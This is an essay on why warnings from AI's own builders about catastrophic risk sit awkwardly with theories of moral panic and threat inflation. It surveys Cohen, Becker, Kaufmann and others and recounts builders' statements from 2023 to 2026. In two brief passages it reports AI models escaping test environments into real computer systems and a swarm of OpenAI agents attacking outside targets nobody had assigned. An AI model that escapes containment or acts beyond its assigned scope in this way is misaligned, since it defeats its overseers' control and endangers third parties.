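# AI Builders Who Warn About AI, and What Their Warnings Mean for Theories of Panic

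## Why warnings from AI's own builders are a puzzle

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including some who run the companies that sell it, have warned in public that it could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Sociologists, political scientists and historians of technology have theories about how societies come to fear things, but these warnings fit them badly. In these theories, alarm mostly comes from campaigners, newspapers and officials, and the makers of the feared thing defend it.

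On Tuesday, September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the reach of his posts at more than 100 million people overnight. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to "slow the pace", though he added that he did not mean a halt (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

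Makers of feared products usually defend them. In January 1954, as research began to tie cigarettes to lung cancer, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers. It was meant to reach 43 million people, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*, a page from an archive of industry documents. In the text, which PBS reproduces, the companies declared, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." Three months later, a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held a hearing in New York on whether comic books were turning children into criminals. William Gaines, a publisher of horror comics who claimed to have started the genre, had asked to speak. According to *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, he told the senators that "Nobody has ever been ruined by a comic" and that he was proud of his magazines.

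*The science of spin*, a 2021 review of how organisations manufacture doubt, gives more examples of such denials, from asbestos companies, makers of the insecticide DDT, opioid manufacturers and America's National Football League. That literature collects cases in which the maker hid a real harm, so it cannot show how often makers in general deny danger. But the motive it describes is general. As *Social Studies of Science and denialism* puts it, an industry with a harmful product has an obvious economic interest in doubt about the harm. Yet while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei wrote that his own industry's product might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

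### Four terms

The scare over comics comes close to a textbook *moral panic*, which is public alarm, out of proportion to the harm, about a person, group or thing said to threaten society's values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term in 1972 with a study of how Britain reacted to two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers. In the United States, the alarm over comics came from a psychiatrist, Fredric Wertham, from civic and religious leaders, and from newspapers that ran editorial campaigns, according to the Center for Legislative Archives' *Congress Investigates*. Wertham was what the sociologist Howard Becker called a *moral entrepreneur*, a person who campaigns to turn a moral concern into a rule. Gaines and his fellow publishers were the *folk devils*, the people blamed in a panic.

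A *technopanic* is a moral panic about a new technology or its use. Political scientists use a related term, *threat inflation*, for presenting a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. They usually apply it to state officials. *Criti-hype* is the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats a technology's sales claims as dangers. Other writers have since applied the term to companies that warn about their own products.

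Moral panic, technopanic and threat inflation are defined by how the alarm compares with the harm, regardless of who starts the alarm. Scholars have found that campaigners, journalists or officials started it in the cases they studied, and have built that finding into their accounts of how a scare unfolds.

### The puzzle as an argument

The difficulty can be set out in three steps.

1. Models of panic place the source of the alarm outside the industry that makes the feared thing, and expect the industry to defend it.
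2. Much of the alarm about AI comes from inside the industry.
3. So either the alarm about AI is not a panic, or the models are incomplete, or the alarm is not what it seems.

Much of the alarm about AI comes from its builders, but not all of it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes a broad public revolt in which builders have little part, including bans on new data centres, street protests, and students who boo any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies. Those people object largely to lost jobs and to the strain on power and water supplies, and a panic theorist would not find the source of these objections odd. The warnings of catastrophe are harder to explain, because even the outsiders a panic theorist would expect to give them rely on what the builders say. When Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, he argued that "The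 very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, as Fortune reported. Meanwhile President Trump, who holds the office that theories of threat inflation would watch most closely, said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen".

Each way out of the puzzle in the third step has a drawback. A panic is alarm in excess of the harm, and we cannot measure the harm by who is alarmed, so alarm from the people who know the technology best can still be a panic. Anyone who denies that the builders' alarm is a panic has to show that the danger is about as large as they say.

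Calling the models of panic incomplete is easier, since scholars based them on cases such as comics and youth subcultures, in which the accused had no reason to join in the accusation. But a model that lets anyone start a panic would no longer predict much.

The remaining way to resolve the puzzle is to treat the warnings as something other than alarm, such as salesmanship. Luccioni and LaCroix do this and also revise the model. They keep the word "panic" but call the AI version inverted, since the fear is spread by company chiefs, chief scientists and major investors, who profit from it because claiming that a product could destroy civilisation also presents it as powerful. This is the fullest published statement of the puzzle in terms of panic theory, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for someone like Coxon, who gave up his job and left the industry. It also assumes that the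 fear exceeds the danger, mostly because the feared systems are speculative. That reason has been weaker since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents still fell very far short of extinction.

The builders' warnings are an *anomaly* for the panic models, meaning an observation that the models did not lead anyone to expect. An anomaly need not refute a theory. When astronomers in the 1840s found Uranus straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws, they kept the laws, inferred an unseen planet and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, but no planet turned up, and physicists eventually replaced the theory. Nobody could tell from the stray orbit alone whether there was an unseen planet or the theory was wrong. Panic models are also far looser than Newton's laws. They describe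 how scares usually go, so one scare that goes differently cannot refute them. It can show that the model needs another actor, or that it holds only for some kinds of scare.

### Four kinds of builder

From here on, "builder" means anyone who has helped create advanced AI. Builders are in at least four different positions, so "the industry" is too broad a category for this question.

Company leaders such as Amodei and Altman have the most money and power at stake and the most control over what their firms say in public. They need investors, customers, recruits and tolerable laws. A warning might attract a recruit who cares about safety but unsettle a customer, so even a cynical leader would have to guess its net effect.

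Employers can dismiss or sideline current staff, which gives staff a reason to keep quiet about anything that embarrasses the firm. The risk depends on what they say. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace AI development. Amodei signed it too, so signing probably carried little risk for his own staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, took a greater risk when he responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing with it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Still, people who work on AI safety have some stake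 in others thinking that safety matters.

Former staff have given up their salaries, which removes most of the employer's hold on them, so their warnings are harder to explain as company messaging. They may still be biased, though, because they own shares in the firm, hold a grudge against it, or enjoy the attention.

Some of the pioneers whose research underlies today's systems, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, hold no company post and have no product to sell. But their reputations are tied to the field, and when they call their life's work dangerous, they also imply that it is important.

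People move between these positions, as Coxon did in a day. The differences are useful because a motive that explains one group's warnings may be missing from another's. For example, if leaders warn to sell, something else must explain the pioneers' warnings.

### Who warns, and whether the warning is right

None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. The two denials of 1954 had similar motives but differed in accuracy. Gaines agreed that profit was one of his motives. He also conceded that he had never tested what his comics did to children; he only gave stories to his friends' children to see whether they enjoyed them and guessed the ending. Even so, his denial was probably nearer the truth than the accusation. According to the Center for Legislative Archives, the subcommittee found that reading comics did not cause teenagers to commit crimes. But *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*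 (Hastings, 2022) quotes the subcommittee's report as calling the mass sale of crime and horror comics to children a "calculated risk" that the country could not afford. The tobacco companies issued the same kind of denial, from the same kind of motive, and were disastrously wrong.

Neither self-interest nor sincerity shows whether a warning is true. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told senators that he had no reasonable doubt about the harm comics did. Even if he was sincere, that was no substitute for the data his critics found missing.

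Motive does matter to a listener who cannot inspect the danger directly and has only the warning to go on. Probability theory says how much. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the builder warns of it". Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction is the probability that the builder would warn if the danger is real, divided by the probability that he would warn if it is not. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the danger is 10 percent likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks the builder was twice as likely to warn if the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If she thinks he would have warned either way, because it sells, the fraction is 1 and she stays at 10 percent. A suspect motive can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but it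 doesn't show that the warning is false, and critics of the industry sometimes make the mistake of inferring that it does. When the warning is useless as evidence, the listener must look at the technology itself.

### Four explanations

If the warnings do not explain themselves, four accounts of them compete for the job.

The first explanation is that the warnings are sincere, and that builders have studied the systems and come to believe they are dangerous. Amodei describes his own change of mind this way. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for the extra time to be useful. He says two things have since persuaded him: AI's growing role in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. One objection is that a person who believed this would stop building. Stanciuc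 reports that researchers usually answer that they carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. That answer is coherent, but it would also be convenient for someone who simply wanted to carry on.

The second account is selection. People who already feared AI may have entered the field because of that fear, hoping to make the technology safer or to build it before someone more careless did. Worry would then be common among builders whatever they learned after joining. They could be just as sincere, but their numbers would be much weaker evidence about AI than if each had become alarmed by what they saw at work.

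The third is advertising. The industry has been suspected for years of calling its products dangerous to make them sound powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) already listed publicity and investment among the things that companies gain from talk of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of control over the future. Coxon evidently expected the charge, since he insisted that his fears were no "marketing stunt".

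The fourth is political advantage. The same 2023 list included giving executives a central place in the debate over regulation, and letting them appear to welcome rules while escaping them for today's less dramatic products. Luccioni and LaCroix add that costly licences and compliance procedures could shut out smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up benefiting the firms they should restrain. Amodei himself says his company has faced this accusation, along with that of hype, for speaking about risk.

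These accounts can all be true at once, though people often argue as if only one could be, because they answer partly different questions. Selection concerns how worried people came to be in the industry, and sincerity concerns whether they mean what they say. Advertising and political advantage concern what a company gains from their warnings, and so perhaps why it allows them or helps them to be heard. All four accounts would be true of a founder who feared AI as a student, started a company because of that fear, warned honestly, and then found that the warnings pleased investors and gave the company access to politicians in Washington. A warning can therefore be both sincere and commercially useful, and proving one does not disprove the other. We can tell the accounts apart only where they predict different behaviour, which happens when a warning costs the speaker money, when the speaker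 has nothing to sell, or when a company that has called for strict rules sees a legislature about to pass them.

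## Who raises the alarm in panic and threat inflation models

The claim that panic models place the source of alarm outside the industry covers several theories with different purposes, and it is truer of some than of others. Checking it requires applying each theory to a case and asking who started the alarm, what they gained, whom they blamed, and what the maker of the feared thing did meanwhile.

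### The Mods and Rockers

At Easter 1964, crowds of young people came to Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. It was the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years. Bored groups scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. Every national newspaper except The Times made it a leading story, under headlines such as "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

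Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, compared the coverage of this and later holiday weekends with local papers, court reports, interviews and his own observations. The national papers described gangs of affluent youths from London on motorbikes and scooters. He found loose crowds, most of whom had come by train or coach or hitched a lift. The youths charged at Clacton had an average of 15 shillings for the whole weekend. A few days after the event, an assistant editor of the Daily Mirror privately called it "a little over-reported".

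Cohen drew a general sequence from this case. People come to see a condition, an episode or a group as a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, the authorities find some way of coping, and the problem then fades or gets worse. In *Moral Panic Analysis*, a review of the field, Critcher (2008) identifies four sets of agents in this sequence: the media, moral entrepreneurs, the "control culture" of police, courts and politicians, and the public, in whose name the others act.

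The media come first and matter most. They gained a story by exaggerating what had happened, predicting that worse would follow, and turning the word "Mod" into a symbol of menace.

Hoteliers and traders in the resorts also raised the alarm. The president of the Brighton Hotels Association said that the town had been "on the very edge of a total riot". Then business people realised that such talk would keep visitors away, and local figures began to complain that the press had exaggerated. One hotelier, Geoffrey Blake, kept campaigning to bring back the birch and bar the youths from his town. When a holiday weekend there passed quietly, he apologised to Cohen, who had travelled a long way and seen no trouble. Cohen remarks that moral entrepreneurs have some interest in seeing the thing they object to continue, because it justifies what they do.

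Magistrates and politicians, as part of the control culture, gave the alarm authority. George Simpson, a magistrate in Margate, called the defendants "sawdust Caesars", and newspapers began to base their picture of events on his speech. Henry Brooke, the Home Secretary, at first resisted, telling Parliament that some reports from Clacton were greatly exaggerated and that the penalties for vandalism were adequate. After the headlines of the next holiday weekend, he introduced a bill to raise the penalties, although two members of Parliament from seaside resorts told the House that their towns had suffered little damage.

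The young people were the folk devils. No company had made them, so they also fill the role that the maker would have in a scare about a product. Few of them could answer the charges in public, and some played up to the accusations. One boy told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque. He had no bank account and had never signed a cheque, but four years later people were still repeating the story as proof that fines had no effect on such youths. Photographers also found willing models, and one persuaded a boy to pose kicking a telephone box. These youths helped to make themselves look dangerous, but none of them warned the public about themselves.

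Some businesses also made money from the folk devils. Brighton shops that had complained about lost trade sold "The Latest Mod Sunglasses", and a South London dance hall painted a white line across its floor to keep Mods and Rockers apart. Cohen calls this commercial exploitation. It is the nearest thing in the original theory to criti-hype, because the shopkeepers were profiting from the image of the same menace they complained about.

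Experts enter the sequence late, to explain a threat others have already named, and they need no technical knowledge of it. Stuart Hall and his colleagues applied moral panic theory to street robbery in 1978. In their definition of a moral panic, quoted in Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, the "experts" are police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors.

### Crusaders and enforcers

Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) divides moral entrepreneurs into those who create rules and those who enforce them. The typical rule creator is a crusader who sees an evil and cannot rest until there is a rule against it. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015) describes enforcers, such as police officers, as less naive and more pragmatic than crusaders. Enforcers gain budgets and a reason to exist. Becker noticed that when enforcement agencies ask for money, they tend to claim both that their work is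 succeeding and that the problem is worse than ever.

His main example was the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, which effectively banned marijuana in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics pressed for the law and supplied magazines with material for alarming articles. At the hearings in Congress, makers of hempseed oil and birdseed, who used the hemp plant lawfully, objected to the bill, and the government changed it to spare them. Marijuana smokers, who got the blame, had no organisation and sent nobody. The makers behaved as panic theorists would expect, defending their own product and leaving the accusation to fall on people with less power.

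Cohen later wrote that a campaign of this kind needs a value to appeal to, someone with the enterprise to push the cause, and either power or access to people who have it. An AI company's chief executive who campaigns for regulation can meet all three conditions. Becker defined moral entrepreneurs by their actions rather than their occupation, and he thought people from the upper levels of society usually dominated their crusades.

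### Three accounts of where a panic begins

Goode and Ben-Yehuda (1994), in *Moral Panics*, focused more on what makes something a moral panic than on the order of events. Critcher lists their five tests. Concern about some group's behaviour must rise, and so must hostility towards the group. At least part of society must agree that the threat is real and caused by the group. The concern must exceed the harm, and it must come and go quickly. The hostility test matters most for AI because it requires an enemy set apart from respectable society.

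Goode and Ben-Yehuda then compare three explanations of how a panic begins. In the grassroots model, ordinary people are already anxious, and they focus that anxiety on a threat. Nobody has to plan the panic or profit from it. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group knowingly exaggerates a threat to draw attention away from problems it cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group model, the alarm comes from what Critcher calls "the middle rungs of power and status", including professional associations, the police and religious groups. Goode and Ben-Yehuda think elites play only a marginal part, and that the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

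Professionals and ordinary citizens worked together in the campaign over missing children in the United States in the 1980s. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981, his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children disappeared every year. The sociologist Joel Best, whose study Critcher summarises, found that the medical professions made such claims, as did social activists, local organisations and government agencies. Congress passed two laws, in 1982 and 1984, before journalists began to attack the numbers. The professionals gained influence over a problem within their expertise, and they blamed predatory strangers.

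Two of these explanations fit parts of the alarm about AI without change. The AI employees' petition looks like the work of an interest group with professional knowledge. The elite-engineered model matches a common charge against company leaders, that talk of extinction distracts from the damage their products do now. But neither model describes a group that says it is producing the threat it warns about.

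### Officials and their secrets

Security scholars study alarm raised by government leaders. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Chaim Kaufmann asks why the United States, with a free press and an elected opposition, accepted false claims about Iraq before it invaded in 2003. President George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, had worked with al-Qaeda, was close to acquiring nuclear weapons, and already had chemical and biological ones. Almost none of these claims held up. Kaufmann argues that the information needed to refute nearly all of them was available before the war, inside and outside the government.

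He also says how to recognise inflation, which the panic theorists leave vague. Officials are inflating a threat if they assume the worst on a series of unrelated questions, demand better evidence for reassuring conclusions than for frightening ones, or argue in a circle. The administration argued in a circle when it treated Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence that he was hostile. A reader could apply these tests just as easily to a chief executive's essay about AI.

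Kaufmann's explanation rests on the advantages of holding office, including control of the agenda. America had tried to contain Iraq for a decade, but from the summer of 2002 officials steered the debate towards how dangerous Saddam was and away from whether containment was working.

Another is control of secret information, which lets officials publish the intelligence that helps them and withhold the rest. Officials told the public that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The government's own centrifuge specialists, at the Department of Energy, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, but most Americans heard little about that disagreement until after the invasion. In this case, the people who knew the technology best were less alarmed than the politicians.

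A president also has more authority on foreign threats than his critics, who cannot see the intelligence he cites. The press might have made up for this, but it mostly deferred. In May 2004 The New York Times told its readers that some of its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been.

*American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), a collection edited by A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, defines threat inflation as the work of elites, a wider group than state officials. Its contributors' explanations include officials misperceiving threats and frightening themselves, and officials frightening voters to win support. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argue that Bush's description of a war on terror after the attacks of September 11, 2001 left leading Democrats with no acceptable way to oppose the invasion of Iraq.

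In this literature, the maker of the feared thing is a foreign enemy who denies having it. In December 2002, Iraq gave United Nations inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons, and after the invasion American searchers found no stockpiles. The denial was broadly true, but Iraq had also made itself look dangerous. Saddam later told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the United States punishing him for keeping inspectors out. A maker can therefore want one audience to fear its weapons and another to believe it has none.

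American arms manufacturers can also profit from an inflated threat, but they sell a defence against the enemy's weapons and have no reason to describe their own missiles as a danger to the customer. AI companies are in a stranger position because they present their own careful development of AI as part of the protection against AI.

### Fear of new technology

The accounts closest to AI deal with fear of new technology. Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) combines research on moral panic with research on security. Thierer, then at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had a reason to find panics because he wanted to discourage governments from restricting digital technologies that no one had yet shown to be harmful.

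In Thierer's account, fear of a new technology has several sources. Older people judge it by the habits of their own youth, and nostalgia makes the past look safer than it was. Journalists and advocacy groups get more attention from bad news, and some intellectuals look down on popular entertainment. Many people also believe that media harm others more than themselves. Politicians then propose bans or precautionary rules, but he usually prefers education and time to adapt.

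The scare over MySpace, an early social network, is a standard example. In the mid-2000s, parents, reporters and officials feared that sexual predators were using the site to find children. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made schools and libraries with certain federal funding block such sites, but the bill died in the Senate. MySpace, the target of the alarm, tried to reassure people that its site was safe. It hired a former federal prosecutor to run its safety work, and in January 2008 it agreed on protective measures with 49 state attorneys general.

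Thierer includes special interests and "industry infighting" among the causes of technopanics, since a company can gain from public worry about a competitor's product, and a company that sells security tools can gain from worry in general. Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton made a broader point in 1995, in a passage that Cohen quotes, when they wrote that business uses moral panics "to promote sales". Thierer's account therefore leads us to expect some technology companies to raise alarms, but only about other companies' technology.

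In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben examines why such scares keep returning. She opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben describes a cycle in four stages. A new technology spreads, and people start to worry about it, above all for the sake of children. Politicians respond by handing the question to scientists. The scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start from nothing. Before they have a useful answer, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

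In Orben's cycle, politicians look responsive and researchers get funding and attention, without having to deceive anyone. The technology gets the blame, but the cycle has no separate stage for its manufacturer. Her article is mainly about how psychologists waste effort, so we can infer little from this omission about what she would expect a manufacturer to do.

### The roles compared

The table sets the roles in these theories beside the people who fill them in the debate about catastrophic risk from AI.

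| Role | Usual occupant in the theories | Occupant in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm | Newspapers, campaigners, worried parents, professional groups; in security, presidents and ministers | Company leaders such as Amodei, staff such as Hubinger, former staff such as Coxon, pioneers such as Hinton and Bengio; also outside campaigners |
| Spreads it | The press | The press, and the builders' own essays and posts |
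| Gives expert opinion | Police chiefs, doctors, psychologists | Largely the builders again, with some academics |
| Holds information that others cannot check | Officials with secret intelligence | Companies, which know most about their unreleased models |
| Turns alarm into rules | Courts, legislators, enforcement agencies | Legislators such as Sanders, who wants a pause; President Trump has dismissed the fears |
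| Takes the blame | Youths, drug users, predators, foreign enemies | AI companies and their leaders, rival developers, or AI itself |
| Makes the feared thing | A target that denies or minimises the danger | The same companies, some of whose leaders warn of the danger and keep building |
| Profits on the side | Newspapers, sellers of protection, shops that sell the folk devil's image | Disputed; critics say the companies, through sales, investment and favourable rules |

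AI is unusual in how often the same names recur in different roles. In the Mods and Rockers case, the editor, the magistrate, the hotelier and the boy on a scooter were different people with different interests. Each could check or contradict the others, as the traders did when they complained about the newspapers. Amodei appears in the table as a source of alarm, an expert, a holder of private information, a maker and, to his critics, a culprit and a profiteer. A reader who distrusts him in one of these roles will find it hard to rely on him in another.

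### How strict the prediction is

None of these theorists states as a rule that makers never raise the alarm. The expectation that they won't comes partly from the cases the theorists chose. Critcher found that 35 years of research on moral panics had concentrated on AIDS, child abuse, drugs, immigration, media violence, street crime and youth deviance. Of these, only media violence is mainly about a lawful industry's product. A researcher who studies muggers and asylum seekers will not come across a manufacturer who agrees with the accusers, so the absence of such manufacturers from the literature is weak evidence that they are rare.

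Critcher's later position comes closest to excluding makers who raise the alarm about their own work. David, Rohloff and colleagues, in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, describe a dispute over whether bankers became folk devils after the 2008 financial crisis. Cohen was willing to add corporate criminals to the usual villains, but Critcher wanted to keep the term "moral panic" for cases in which elites strengthen their control by scapegoating outsiders and underdogs. By that definition, a company chief who frightens the public about his own company's work isn't starting a moral panic, however exaggerated the fear. This exclusion follows from how Critcher defines the term, so it isn't a finding about how makers behave.

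Cohen made the testable prediction that a successful panic needs a "suitable enemy", meaning a soft target with little power and preferably no access to public debate. He gave the example of the London police. In 1999, an official inquiry accused them of institutional racism after their failed investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. The accusation never grew into a full panic, partly because the police were powerful and had newspapers on their side. David and colleagues report a similar argument about alcohol. Fear of gin in the eighteenth century led to eight acts of Parliament, but recent alarm about binge drinking in Britain stalled because too many powerful businesses profited from late-night drinking.

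These cases imply that a powerful maker will use its power to suppress a scare. AI companies have money, lobbyists and press attention, and some of their leaders have used that attention to spread fear. This conflicts with the theory more directly than anything else in these models. The conflict is partial, since a company can spread fear in its essays while lobbying against particular laws.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's interest-group model includes professionals who raise alarms about matters they know well, even if they have a stake in the outcome. AI researchers who sign petitions fit it about as well as doctors who campaigned over missing children. Unlike those doctors, however, the researchers help create the problem they warn about, because they build the technology.

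Threat inflation theory can also cover AI builders. Kaufmann wrote about a government, but Thrall and Cramer's definition refers to elites, which include the heads of large technology companies. Its mechanisms apply too. Unless the company lets independent experts look, an outsider who hears that an unreleased model behaved dangerously is in much the same position as a newspaper reader in 2002 who heard about Iraq's aluminum tubes. The theory applies most easily when a chief executive warns about what a competitor or a foreign government might build, because the threat then comes from someone else, as it does when a president warns about another country's weapons.

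Thierer and Orben did not study makers who warn about their own products. They also wrote about technologies that people were already using at home, whereas the builders' worst fears are about systems that do not exist yet. One part of Orben's cycle does bear on AI, which is her assumption that politicians hand the question to scientists outside the industry. With AI, many of the scientists best able to answer that question work for the companies or used to, so a politician who asks for expert advice may get it from an interested party.

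Some of the alarm about AI may lie outside the theory of moral panic. Cohen left out the scare over mad cow disease because people treated it mainly as a technical danger and only secondarily as someone's wrongdoing, and Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that such risks need their own models. A warning that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system is technical in this sense, but Coxon's charge that two companies are gambling with people's lives is a moral accusation against specific culprits.

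All these theories assume that the people who raise the alarm are different from the people who get blamed. The first step of the puzzle is therefore too broad, because panic theory can explain an alarm from inside an industry if the speaker blames someone else. Coxon, after he resigned, was a familiar kind of accuser with inside knowledge of his target. A leader who warns about reckless competitors fits Thierer's account of industry infighting. The theories don't account for a leader or employee who says his own company's work might kill everyone and keeps doing that work. So how anomalous the warnings are depends on what each builder has said about his own part in the danger.

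## What AI's builders have said, and which builders disagree

The modern record of builders' warnings begins in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### 2023: a pause letter, two pioneers and one sentence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. They asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

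The builders who signed included Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal; Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI; and Musk. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He incorporated a competitor, xAI, the same month he signed, so a pause would have held back a company he was about to compete with.

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did not sign the letter, and no laboratory paused. Altman complained in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful, and has since compared aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

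Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the letter either, but on May 1 The New York Times reported that he had resigned from Google. He was 75 and had worked there since 2013, when Google bought his small company. The article led some readers to think he had quit to criticize Google. Hinton corrected this the same day, writing that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had behaved responsibly.

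Hinton used to think that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but he had changed his mind. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and then share all of it at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He had no detailed policy to offer, but he thought companies should not make their systems much bigger until they knew whether they could control them.

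Bengio changed his view in the same months. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but in July he told a Senate subcommittee that it might take only a few years. He asked for regulation, international agreements and much more safety research. He told the BBC that he felt "lost", and in August he published an essay on how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they are proud of could end in catastrophe. He kept his professorship, so he gave up less than Hinton did, but he also had no AI company to promote. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI and raises money from donors who share his concern.

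The company leaders joined in on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The organisers had invited Musk, but he was not among the first signers.

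The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about how much attention the danger deserves. A signer did not have to believe that extinction by AI was likely, or that AI would kill people the way a virus or a bomb does.

The signers also asked for no specific measure. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said he had kept the statement short because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The brevity widened support, since people who disagreed about licences, pauses and treaties could all sign. It also let a chief executive sign without committing his company to anything. Altman had asked senators two weeks earlier for an agency to license the most powerful models, but that was his own proposal, and signing the statement did not mean endorsing it.

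### Staff speak up, and leaders decline a ban

The warnings of 2024 came mostly from employees criticizing their own companies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was still building AI, and his criticism happened to suit his new employer.

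On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction, and argued that companies know far more about these dangers than they are required to disclose.

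The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter, but no head of a leading AI company signed it. The letter was addressed to those leaders, so their absence reveals little about their views of the danger. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not dare to use their names, which shows why counting signatures understates concern among staff.

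In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its statement on superintelligence called on governments to prohibit development until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with people as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. At least one serving OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, also signed, but Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not.

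By then, the pioneers Hinton and Bengio were asking for a halt to the project that the company leaders were raising money to complete, although both groups had signed the same one-sentence statement in 2023.

### September 2026

Amodei had been sounding more worried all year. In January he published a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", on the dangers of powerful AI. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. A later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares lawmakers trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

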